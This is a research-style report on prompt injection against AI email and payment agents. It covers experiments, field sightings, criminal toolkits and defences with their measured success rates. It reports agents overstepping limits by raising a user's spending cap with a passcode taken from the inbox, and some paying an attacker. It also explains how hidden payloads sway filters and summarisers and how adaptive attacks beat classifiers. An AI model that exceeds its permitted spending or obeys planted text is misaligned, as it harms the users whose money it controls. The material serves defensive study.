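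Most of the models' requests behind the higher figure followed the stated rules, because the prompt in that setup authorised documented transfers to a particular address, and the history showed earlier transfers to it with valid codes. Across the three setups with a list of approved payees, 99.4% of the requests named a payee on the list. The setups also used different attacks, so the 0.1% figure does not show that spending limits alone made the models safer.

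Agents can waste money even when nobody gives them a hidden instruction. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom set traps. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Nine models fell for a trap at least once, and 79% of these errors involved repeat charges or charges above the seller's published prices. Accounts departments know these problems as duplicate invoices and overcharging. Matching invoices to orders and recording paid invoice numbers would prevent them, but paying only to stored accounts would not, because the money goes to the correct supplier.

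### When an agent raises its own spending limit

A spending limit should reduce the damage from a bad payment call, but only if the agent can't raise it. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) at Cornell Tech and Yale tested this with ten models. They used wallets from Circle, which issues USDC, a digital currency worth about one dollar per coin. A wallet's owner can cap what an agent may spend, and changing the cap requires entering a one-time passcode that Circle emails to the owner.

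The agent could use the wallet, browse the web and read the owner's email. The wallet held 10 USDC and had a daily cap of 0.01 USDC. The system prompt told the agent to act only on the user's instructions and to treat emails as data. None of the tasks mentioned the cap or how to change it. The researchers ran three experiments, with 20 runs per model in each.

| User's task | What the attacker sent | Models that raised the cap in at least one run |
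|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | Nothing | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same three invoices | An email that set a deadline and said raising the cap was acceptable | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Emails impersonating the user and asking for 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

The widely reported nine-of-ten result comes from the experiment without an attacker. The agent could pay only one of the three invoices under the cap, so it sometimes asked for a higher cap and took the passcode from the inbox. The agent failed to respect the user's limit, but this was not a prompt injection. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports the figure under a headline that fits only the inbox-summary experiment.

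The "at least one run" criterion can also include models that rarely raise the cap. A model that did so in only 5% of runs would have a 64% chance of doing it at least once in 20 (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The nine models varied widely in how often they raised the cap, and more capable models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one that never tried to raise it. It paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices. But 20 runs without a failure can't rule out occasional failures, since a model with a 14% failure rate would complete 20 runs without one about 5% of the time.

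Adding an attacker's email to the invoice task had no clear overall effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes raised the cap unprompted, but they became less likely to raise it when the email was present, because they recognised the email as a probable injection and left the decision to the user.

The inbox-summary experiment is the best evidence about theft. The user had not asked for any payment, so any transfer resulted from the attacker's emails. The attack frequently worked on models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek, and worked once on Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash. It mostly failed on the newer Gemini and the GPT and Claude models. The researchers had revised the emails by hand to work on as many models as possible, and they expect an attacker who tailored the emails to one model could do better.

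Circle has since warned in its documentation against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the passcodes. The furniture maker could make the same mistake if its bank sent approval codes to the shared mailbox. An assistant that reads that mailbox could obtain the code for a payment it had prepared itself, and the bank could not tell that no person had approved the payment.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove this more generally for a person who can reach a payment service only through a computer that the agent completely controls. The agent can run its own copy of the person's side of the exchange, read every message from the service, and send whatever reply the person would have sent to approve the payment. The service therefore receives exactly the same messages as it would after a genuine approval. A longer passcode or a more elaborate exchange on the same computer can't fix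 this, so approval has to involve something outside the agent's reach. The agent in the experiment had only a few tools, and so less control than the proof assumes, but access to the email was enough.

### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed losses

Reports of stolen money need checking against the original research. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler's research does not establish any such loss. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

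Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In one, a criminal built websites that posed as programming documentation. Hidden text on one site presented a $3 licence as the fix for a software error and instructed AI agents to buy it by card or cryptocurrency. The other campaign promoted a fake version of a finance website and included no request for payment.

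The criminal's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the money may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site showed the same payment options to human visitors.

In its own test, Zscaler gave 26 models tools for browsing and making payments, with no spending limit and no real money. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but they come from an isolated test environment. They show that the payload on a real website can work on some models, but don't show that any agent has paid outside the test.

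Similarly, in the October invoice campaign, criminals sent a real payload to real companies, but neither Trent's account nor the tests he describes identify a victim. The $500,000 fraud that Scholten describes was also an attempt, and it relied on deceiving people. In the experiment with Circle's wallets, agents sent real digital currency to an address the researchers controlled, but the amounts were worth about two cents and the researchers had supplied the money.

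No company in the cases described here is known to have lost money because its AI agent obeyed text planted in an invoice. Known victims of prompt injection are few even when other kinds of harm are included. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace put the number at only a handful in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026).

The lack of confirmed losses is only partly reassuring, because such losses may be misclassified. If the furniture maker discovered that EUR 9,000 had gone to the wrong account, its accountant would probably record it as ordinary business email compromise. The displayed invoice would show the correct account, and nobody would find the hidden one unless someone had kept the original file and the text that the model received. A dispute over who should bear the loss would depend on the same records.

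## What attackers have been sending to AI email readers

In tests, text planted in an email has caused AI tools to falsify summaries, leak data and start payments. In real mail so far, most of the planted text that email-security companies describe finding was meant to get a fraudulent message past a spam filter, and very little was meant for an assistant like the furniture maker's. Scholten and Filar wrote in June 2026 that attempts to mislead AI security tools made up almost all the injections Sublime Security was seeing, but they gave no number of emails or time period.

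### A filter also reads documents

An email normally passes through a filter before it reaches a mailbox. Older filters score the words, links and sender. Some newer ones also give the message to a language model, along with the developer's instructions for recognising fraud. The model returns a verdict, and ordinary software delivers or quarantines the message accordingly.

A model that filters email has the same weakness as one that summarises it, because both read text written by outsiders. The harm comes from a changed verdict, which doesn't itself leak data or move money but lets a phishing email reach the clerk, who may assume that the company's security software has checked it. The filter processes every message, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to request a summary.

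Deleting hidden text is a less complete solution for a filter than for a summariser. A summariser's users usually don't want the hidden text, but a filter needs to take its presence into account because it may be a sign of fraud.

### Hidden newsletters and novels

In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, published two examples of the injections the company was finding most often. The first was a fake notice about a cloud-storage account that also contained, in font size zero, the small print from a genuine Adidas newsletter. The sender had probably taken it from a public archive of marketing emails, hoping that filters that had accepted the newsletter would accept the scam too. The second was a fake health-insurance announcement that contained a passage from an online romance novel, in almost the same colour as the background.

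Neither passage contained an instruction to an AI. Padding works by changing what the message as a whole appears to be. Suppose a crude filter measures the share of suspicious words in a message. If 10 of the 40 words in a scam are suspicious, the share is 25%. Adding 400 harmless words that the recipient can't see lowers it to about 2% (10 of 440). A language model doesn't count words like this, but padding can still affect its judgement. Cisco Talos found that a little hidden text made GPT-4o mini misclassify a phishing email.

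Bertiger and Wescott think rich enough padding could change the verdict on an email if the other signs of fraud were weak. In their first example the signs were strong, including urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Sublime's software flagged both emails.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports the largest count of such emails, with more than a million detected between April and mid-July 2026. These phishing emails offered gift cards or warned of expiring reward points, and contained hidden stories and project notes as padding. Generative AI lets the senders write a different story for every email, so a filter can't identify the campaign by repeated text. Barracuda doesn't say how many emails it scanned or how many of the phishing emails reached an inbox.

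Barracuda calls this "text salting" and says it can confuse AI filters as well as the older spam filters it was developed to beat. The million emails therefore can't all be counted as attempts to influence a language model. The sender may only have wanted to defeat a keyword search, as with the tag characters in the loan spam that Microsoft measured.

### Instructions to the filter

Some emails contain text written for AI. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one, found by the security company StrongestLayer, that was sent on 6 September 2025 and disguised as an invoice notice from Booking.com. The email contained hidden instructions for any language model to classify it as harmless, along with a ready-made assessment of it as a routine, low-risk business message. The hidden text also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably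 to confuse software that detects an email's language.

The attached file exploited Follina, a Windows flaw patched in 2022, to download a second file. That file also contained text aimed at language models, so the attacker seems to have expected AI to inspect the malware as well as the email. StrongestLayer's co-founder, Muhammad Rizwan, told SC Media that AI security tools often have better protection than general chatbots but are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. The article gives no count of the emails and no evidence that a filter accepted the false assessment.

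An attacker can also try to stop the filter from reaching a verdict. TechInformed reports that researchers at Proofpoint, another email-security company, found a fake Gmail password notice with hidden instructions meant to make an AI detector reason repeatedly. Proofpoint said the message could then pass undetected. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* also describes extended reasoning as a way to delay a classification or cause a wrong one. The danger would depend on whether the filter holds or delivers an email when its analysis runs out of time.

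Scholten and Filar's June 2026 article describes a more elaborate email, from a campaign that used hacked business accounts and subject lines about payments. Its link went through a Google address to a page that stole passwords. A passage in small grey type followed the visible message after a long blank space. The passage resembled a browser's record of its open tabs, and part of it was in the first person, as if an AI were explaining how it used the record and that it ignored any embedded commands.

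Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make the filter's model mistake the passage for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. This is plausible because Ye and colleagues found that writing in the style of a model's reasoning can override the labels that mark where text came from. But the passage contains no request to classify the email as harmless. Scholten and Filar suggest that the fake tab record might instead have been a tracking code, or data for the phishing page to read. A careless sender who pasted in text from an AI tool could also have produced much the same email. Sublime flagged it partly because of the link, the unfamiliar sender and an unrelated email thread at the bottom. The article doesn't include the number of copies.

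### Emails aimed at assistants

Reports of malicious emails aimed at AI assistants go back at least to Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), published that July. Barracuda wrote that its analysts had found malicious instructions inside harmless-looking emails, but it gave no sample or count. Its example was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, apparently EchoLeak, which researchers discovered.

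Barracuda's findings of 7 October 2026, as reported by Mascellino, describe an email that had the same mailbox as its sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge reputation. The email included a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. A clerk who had ignored the email might then open it after reading such a summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

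Another of Barracuda's examples is close to the furniture maker's situation. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add an urgent task telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. The attack works if an employee trusts the summary enough to make the change, even if the AI has no payment tool. Mascellino lists this among real-world examples but gives no date, number of emails or victim.

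Finding such an email also doesn't show that a model received the payload, because that depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the message (Arntz, 2026, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*).

*Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?*, from the security-training company KnowBe4, describes injections as a way past an assistant's guardrails to the data in an inbox. This warning is about what an attack could achieve and doesn't show how often criminals attempt one.

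Bertiger and Wescott think real cases are scarce because agents that manage mailboxes are still uncommon, and they expect few attacks on such agents until that changes. Every phishing email already has to get past a filter, whereas a payload for an assistant is wasted on a recipient who doesn't have one. The $88,000 invoice campaign of October 2026 included a payload for email agents, which suggests that some criminals now think such payloads are worth trying.

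#### Injection tools for sale

Criminals may soon need less skill to attempt indirect prompt injection. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. These tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that already contain injection payloads.

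A calendar invitation can carry the payload in the meeting's description, where it looks like an agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the meeting appeared automatically in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it, so an assistant summarising the calendar could process the payload without the user opening anything. The payload contained instructions to send company data to a location the attacker controlled and then remove the instructions.

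Some of the products may not work. One PDF contained an instruction to send all the company's spreadsheets to the attacker, but Proofpoint notes that it was in a part of the file that an agent might never process. The file did pass VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, because it contained nothing harmful except the instruction.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, not that anyone has used the product successfully. Proofpoint's researchers had not yet seen payloads of this kind in regular or large-scale use. They speculated that criminals had little incentive to change methods while deceiving people still worked so well.

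### How planted web pages compare

The two web campaigns that Zscaler documented in July 2026 depended on agents finding the attackers' pages, so the criminals manipulated search results to rank their sites higher. Someone attacking by email doesn't need to do this. The criminals placed some of the injected text off-screen and some in structured metadata, a machine-readable description of the page that visitors never see.

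Zscaler tested AI models on the fake site from the campaign that impersonated a finance website. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made that mistake when given the genuine site for comparison. This is roughly how a payment system uses a vendor master file to check an invoice.

Web pages can also carry payloads for filters. The Proofpoint researchers cite a case from Unit 42, a threat-research group, in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviewed ads. Zscaler counted two campaigns and Unit 42's case is a single page, so neither gives a rate to compare with email.

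### Why Sublime's figures are hard to compare

Sublime Security classifies injections as direct or indirect by the attacker's goal rather than by how the text reaches the model, and this affects what its figures mean.

| What the email contains | Sublime's term | Usual research term |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command telling an assistant to forward mail | Direct | Indirect |
| Hidden command telling a filter to return a harmless verdict | Indirect | Indirect |
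| Hidden newsletter text with no command | Indirect | Indirect if it sways a language model, otherwise ordinary filter evasion |

The last row affects the counts most because padding is so common. Suppose a company finds 990 emails with padding, 9 with commands to a filter, and 1 with a command to an assistant. Under Sublime's definitions, 999 of the 1,000 injections (99.9%) are indirect. A researcher who counted only commands in the same emails would find ten injections and might report that a tenth of attacks target assistants.

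Bertiger and Wescott say that prompt injection in what they call "headline form", such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, makes up less than 1% of what they see. They don't say whether that is a share of injections, of malicious emails or of all mail. Together with their two examples, the figure suggests that much of Sublime's "almost all" is padding rather than commands to an AI.

### What detections can and can't establish

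Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. This affects which cases the companies publish and how they describe them, but it doesn't make the samples false. Sublime published enough of the source code for other specialists to check its interpretation.

In a product article, Proofpoint calls indirect injection "alarmingly effective" without giving an attack success rate, and advertises detection that is 99.999% effective without explaining how it tested this. The company's threat researchers, however, wrote that most reporting on the subject came from research and speculation instead of observed attacks. Their account deserves more weight because it does less to promote Proofpoint's products.

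A detection is also evidence only of an attempt. Sublime's figures cover emails it caught, so they would omit any that fooled its software. A company can find some of these later, when a user reports them, but the cause is hard to identify. If a padded phishing email reaches the clerk's inbox, the padding may have changed the filter's verdict, or the filter may have missed the email even without the padding. A count based on hidden text or commands would also miss visible forged threads of the kind Gibney tested.

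Surveys don't supply the missing data. Proofpoint surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries in January 2026. According to TechInformed, half of the organisations with AI security controls reported a suspicious or confirmed incident related to AI. That category covers far more than prompt injection, and the sample leaned towards senior staff at large companies. More relevantly, only a third of organisations were fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI. The handful of known victims that Darktrace reported in May could therefore be an undercount, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

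Sceptics also cite evidence on a different question, whether AI has made criminals better at email fraud. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop*, published on 4 December 2026, disputes that it has and calls the reality "much sloppier". Selena Larson, a Proofpoint researcher, had made a similar case at a conference in Dublin in November. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports her example of TA4903, a group that specialises in business email compromise. Since the group began using AI, its messages have often not matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have had no text.

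Larson was talking about criminals who use AI to write attacks, not about attacks on AI readers, so her evidence can't show that prompt injection is rare or harmless. But it does make accidents a more credible explanation for puzzling samples such as the fake browser record. Larson also argues that defence stays the same whether or not AI is involved. That is largely true of a padded phishing email, which still has a malicious link or attachment for a filter to find, but less true of an invoice email whose only harmful part is a hidden line addressed to the summariser.

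## Training models to ignore planted instructions and screening for them

A hidden instruction in an email does no harm if the model summarising the email ignores it. Developers try to prevent these attacks by marking document text as data, training models to rank instructions by source, and adding separate classifiers that screen for planted instructions. These defences make an attack less likely to succeed, but how much they help depends largely on whether the attacker has studied them.

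### Marking document text as data

Spotlighting, Microsoft's marking method, changes a document's text before it enters the context so that the model can recognise it as outside material. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions. In each, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, when it summarised documents that contained payloads.

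| Version | What the software does to the document | Attack success rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | Nothing | 50–60% | |
| Delimiting | Puts a special symbol before and after it | About half as high | An attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with an unusual character, as in "pay^within^30^days" | 3.1% | None found on four standard language tests |
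| Encoding | Converts it all to a code such as base64, which a capable model can decode | 0.0% | Weaker models misread the text |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document, without marking the text, made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These rates come from an easy test. All 1,000 documents contained variations on one simple payload, which told the model to reply with a single keyword, and nobody revised the payloads to get past the marking. Decoding errors also matter more for invoices than for most documents, because an invented digit in an amount or account number could cause the same error that the defence is meant to prevent. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes made mistakes or invented text while decoding, though GPT-4 decoded text much more reliably.

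Google has protected its Gemini models with a version of spotlighting that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the payload's key words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to read them as commands. The defence would therefore probably be weaker in some languages. This explanation also suggests that the model had not learned a general rule about treating marked text as data.

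Marking does not show which of a supplier's requests a model should act on, or whether the supplier's figures are true. Even if the model interpreted the marking perfectly, marking would therefore not protect against a forged thread like Gibney's.

### Training models to rank instructions

Models can be trained to rank instructions by their source. In the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They generated examples of conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, and trained a model to selectively ignore the lower-ranked ones. The model became much more resistant to attacks, even types that were not in its training, with little loss of ordinary ability.

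Developers usually signal a message's rank with the special markers around it, or by adding a set of numbers representing the rank to each token's embedding. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) suggests that a signal given only at the input may weaken as the text passes through the model's layers, and proposes supplying it inside the model as well. Other researchers have added ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and treats a breach of the platform's safety rules as more serious than a breach at a lower level.

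Ranking adds no separate step when an email arrives, so it causes little delay. But a business can't normally add it, because it requires retraining the model, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out. The furniture maker has to rely on its model's developer and on the software that assigns the ranks. *When Context Gets Root* describes attacks in which that software moves outside text to a higher rank. The attacker then doesn't need to forge a label or confuse the model, and a model that ranks instructions well will follow the payload more faithfully.

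A ranking of instructions resolves conflicts between them, but many fraudulent emails don't conflict with the user's instructions. If a clerk tells the assistant to deal with supplier mail, for example, a fraudulent request to record a new bank account fits that instruction.

### Screening for payloads

A screening classifier is a separate program that checks an email before the model receives it, or checks the model's answer and tool calls afterwards. If the classifier flags something, the software can block the email or withhold the answer. Screening is the easiest defence to buy because a company can add a classifier to almost any model.

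*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of detector. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a text classifier, a model trained to recognise the wording of payloads. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether an email contains an injection. TaskTracker examines a language model's internal activity before and after it processes the email, and raises an alarm if the change suggests that the model has switched to a different task.

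Text classifiers and LLM judges both have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. A classifier strict enough to catch every request to send something would also flag ordinary office mail, while a more lenient one misses payloads that resemble ordinary mail, as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak. An LLM judge can consider more context, but it costs more to run and could also be manipulated by the attacker's text, since it is a language model too.

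### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft and its academic partners tested these defences in a public contest against a simulated email assistant. Each participant played an attacker who could email the assistant's user. The user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of recent messages. An attack succeeded if the email reached the model, got past the defence, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest of the four tasks, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

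The organisers told participants which defence they faced and, after each submission, which steps had worked. Participants could not see the assistant's reply or the exact name of its email tool. The assistant ran on either Phi-3, an open Microsoft model, or GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two rounds.

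About 3,000 of the 370,724 submissions in the first round, fewer than 1%, succeeded completely. The detectors caught another 21,400 that had otherwise achieved their goal. The table compares the defences.

| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average submissions before a team's first success | Working attacks detected in a later replay | False alarms on real email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60–68% | 0.0% |
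| Spotlighting | 52.9% | | Does not detect attacks | |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76–95% | 4.0–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The columns come from separate analyses. The share of teams is for the hardest task with GPT-4o mini and excludes teams that never attempted it. The average number of submissions covers only teams that succeeded, and the number varied enormously between those teams. The ranges cover different versions of a detector.

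The text classifier was the weakest defence overall, and it did worse as the attackers improved, detecting only 43–49% of the working attacks from the second round. It raised no false alarms on a sample of 1,000 real emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The other detectors caught more attacks but also flagged some of the harmless emails.

Because attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 5% means that most flagged emails will be harmless. Suppose the furniture maker receives 10,000 emails, one of which contains a payload. An LLM judge with the rates in the table would almost certainly flag the payload, along with about 500 harmless emails. All the defences together would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real alarm too. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that the combined rate would be too high for normal use without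 further adjustment.

The assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the detected submissions but only 4% of the undetected ones. Part of this gap arises because participants sent some harmless emails to test the defences, but the gap also suggests that wording mild enough to evade a detector is often too mild to steer the model.

Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded least often when the user asked for a summary of two emails. More teams succeeded when the context contained ten emails. The position of the attacker's email also differed between the tasks, so the number of emails may not be the only cause. A company could still reasonably test whether its assistant is safer when it handles messages in small batches.

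For the second round, the organisers strengthened the detectors, removed special markers from submissions, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No attack then succeeded against GPT-4o mini when all the defences were combined. This is the contest's most encouraging result, but the organisers made these changes together, so nobody can tell which one mattered.

#### Old attacks on newer models

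After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that participants had not targeted. GPT-4o followed 58% of them, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 at high reasoning 22.8%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed 32%. On older tests built from a few fixed templates, Meta SecAlign had failed less than 5% of the time and GPT-5 at most 0.2%.

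The difference shows how much a low score can depend on the test. Many of the contest emails read like messages from a colleague, with an excuse, some time pressure and a polite request, while the older tests relied heavily on stock commands.

Attackers may not need hundreds of people to produce such variety. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort successful attacks into 12 types of technique and then write 500 new ones. Without revision, 18% of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% worked on GPT-5.2.

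### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat a specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, used such attacks on 12 published defences, ten of which were meant to stop prompt injection. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

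| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks document text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep marked instructions and data apart | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers that screen text | Above 90% for each |
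| PIGuard | Another classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the document stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags tool calls that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two defences were designed to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers, and they failed in 96% to 100% of cases.

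The main automated attack searched for effective payloads. One language model wrote candidates, and the researchers' software tried each on the defended system and scored the result. The model then tried to improve the most promising ones. The fixed payloads supplied with AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the search raised this to more than 95%.

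These percentages measure what an attacker can achieve after a long search, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would work. The tests also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which the researchers considered less realistic, so the results are only indirect evidence about payments.

People did even better than the search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and collectively beat all 40 challenges. On a set of cases that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in each case.

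Many of the successful payloads looked harmless. Some presented the attacker's goal as a company policy or as a routine step required before the user's task. Classifiers could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

The search could use a classifier's confidence score after every attempt, whereas a criminal emailing the furniture maker would not see that score and would usually get no reply. Nasr and colleagues defend giving attackers this advantage because security research normally assumes an attacker who knows the system and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence that works only against uninformed attackers can fail as soon as someone studies it. Their assumption is reasonable for widely sold products, because a criminal can often subscribe to the same email assistant as the victim and practise on a private account.

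Nobody beat the full set of defences with GPT-4o mini in the second round of Microsoft's contest, which seems to conflict with these results. Nasr and colleagues report that combining classifiers did not stop their attacks. But the contest combined a wider range of defences, including TaskTracker and an LLM judge, and its second round lasted only five weeks. The combination withstood hundreds of motivated people for that time, but a longer automated search might still break it.

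Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which continue to turn up in real mail. But a good score against old payloads is not evidence that a classifier will stop new ones.

### Success rates for current models

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than those of 2025, but attack success rates vary widely between tests. One of the broadest independent comparisons from autumn 2026 is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which hides malicious instructions in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. An attack counts as successful if the agent does serious harm, such as leaking data or running ransomware. PromptArmor tried each test case five times.

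| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

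The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, so a company's choice of model matters. The order of the leading models is less certain because their margins of error overlap. PromptArmor has a reason to publish high rates because it sells security services and its own staff discovered the attacks used in the test. But this also means the payloads were newer than those in many public tests. PromptArmor says this is the only known test in which any attack worked on Gemini 4 Carbon.

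Developers' own figures for successful attacks tend to be lower. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a company that processes invoices. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 had the same weakness, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August.

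Anthropic's July results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the choice of test matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the model as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In PromptArmor's test, however, they succeeded against Opus 5 10.0% of the time with only five attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included.

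Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios can't rule out a true success rate of around 2%. A bigger problem is that the next attacker may try something the testers did not. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which 72 scenarios, each run ten times, produced no successful attack. Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

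OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some designers now assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what the model can do.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A low success rate per attempt can become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

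1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5%, the formula gives these results:

| Independent attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63). If OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol is a rate per attempt, an attacker would need 24 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

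#### Why real attempts are not independent

Published results for older Claude models show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, without added safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
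|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100 or more. A likely reason is that the risk varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that attacks succeed 5% of the time on average. If every task has a 5% risk on each attempt, 100 attempts on a task have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If the attack instead always works on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, 100 attempts per task succeed on no more tasks than one attempt does. Real models seem to lie between these extremes. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of zero even after 200 attempts.

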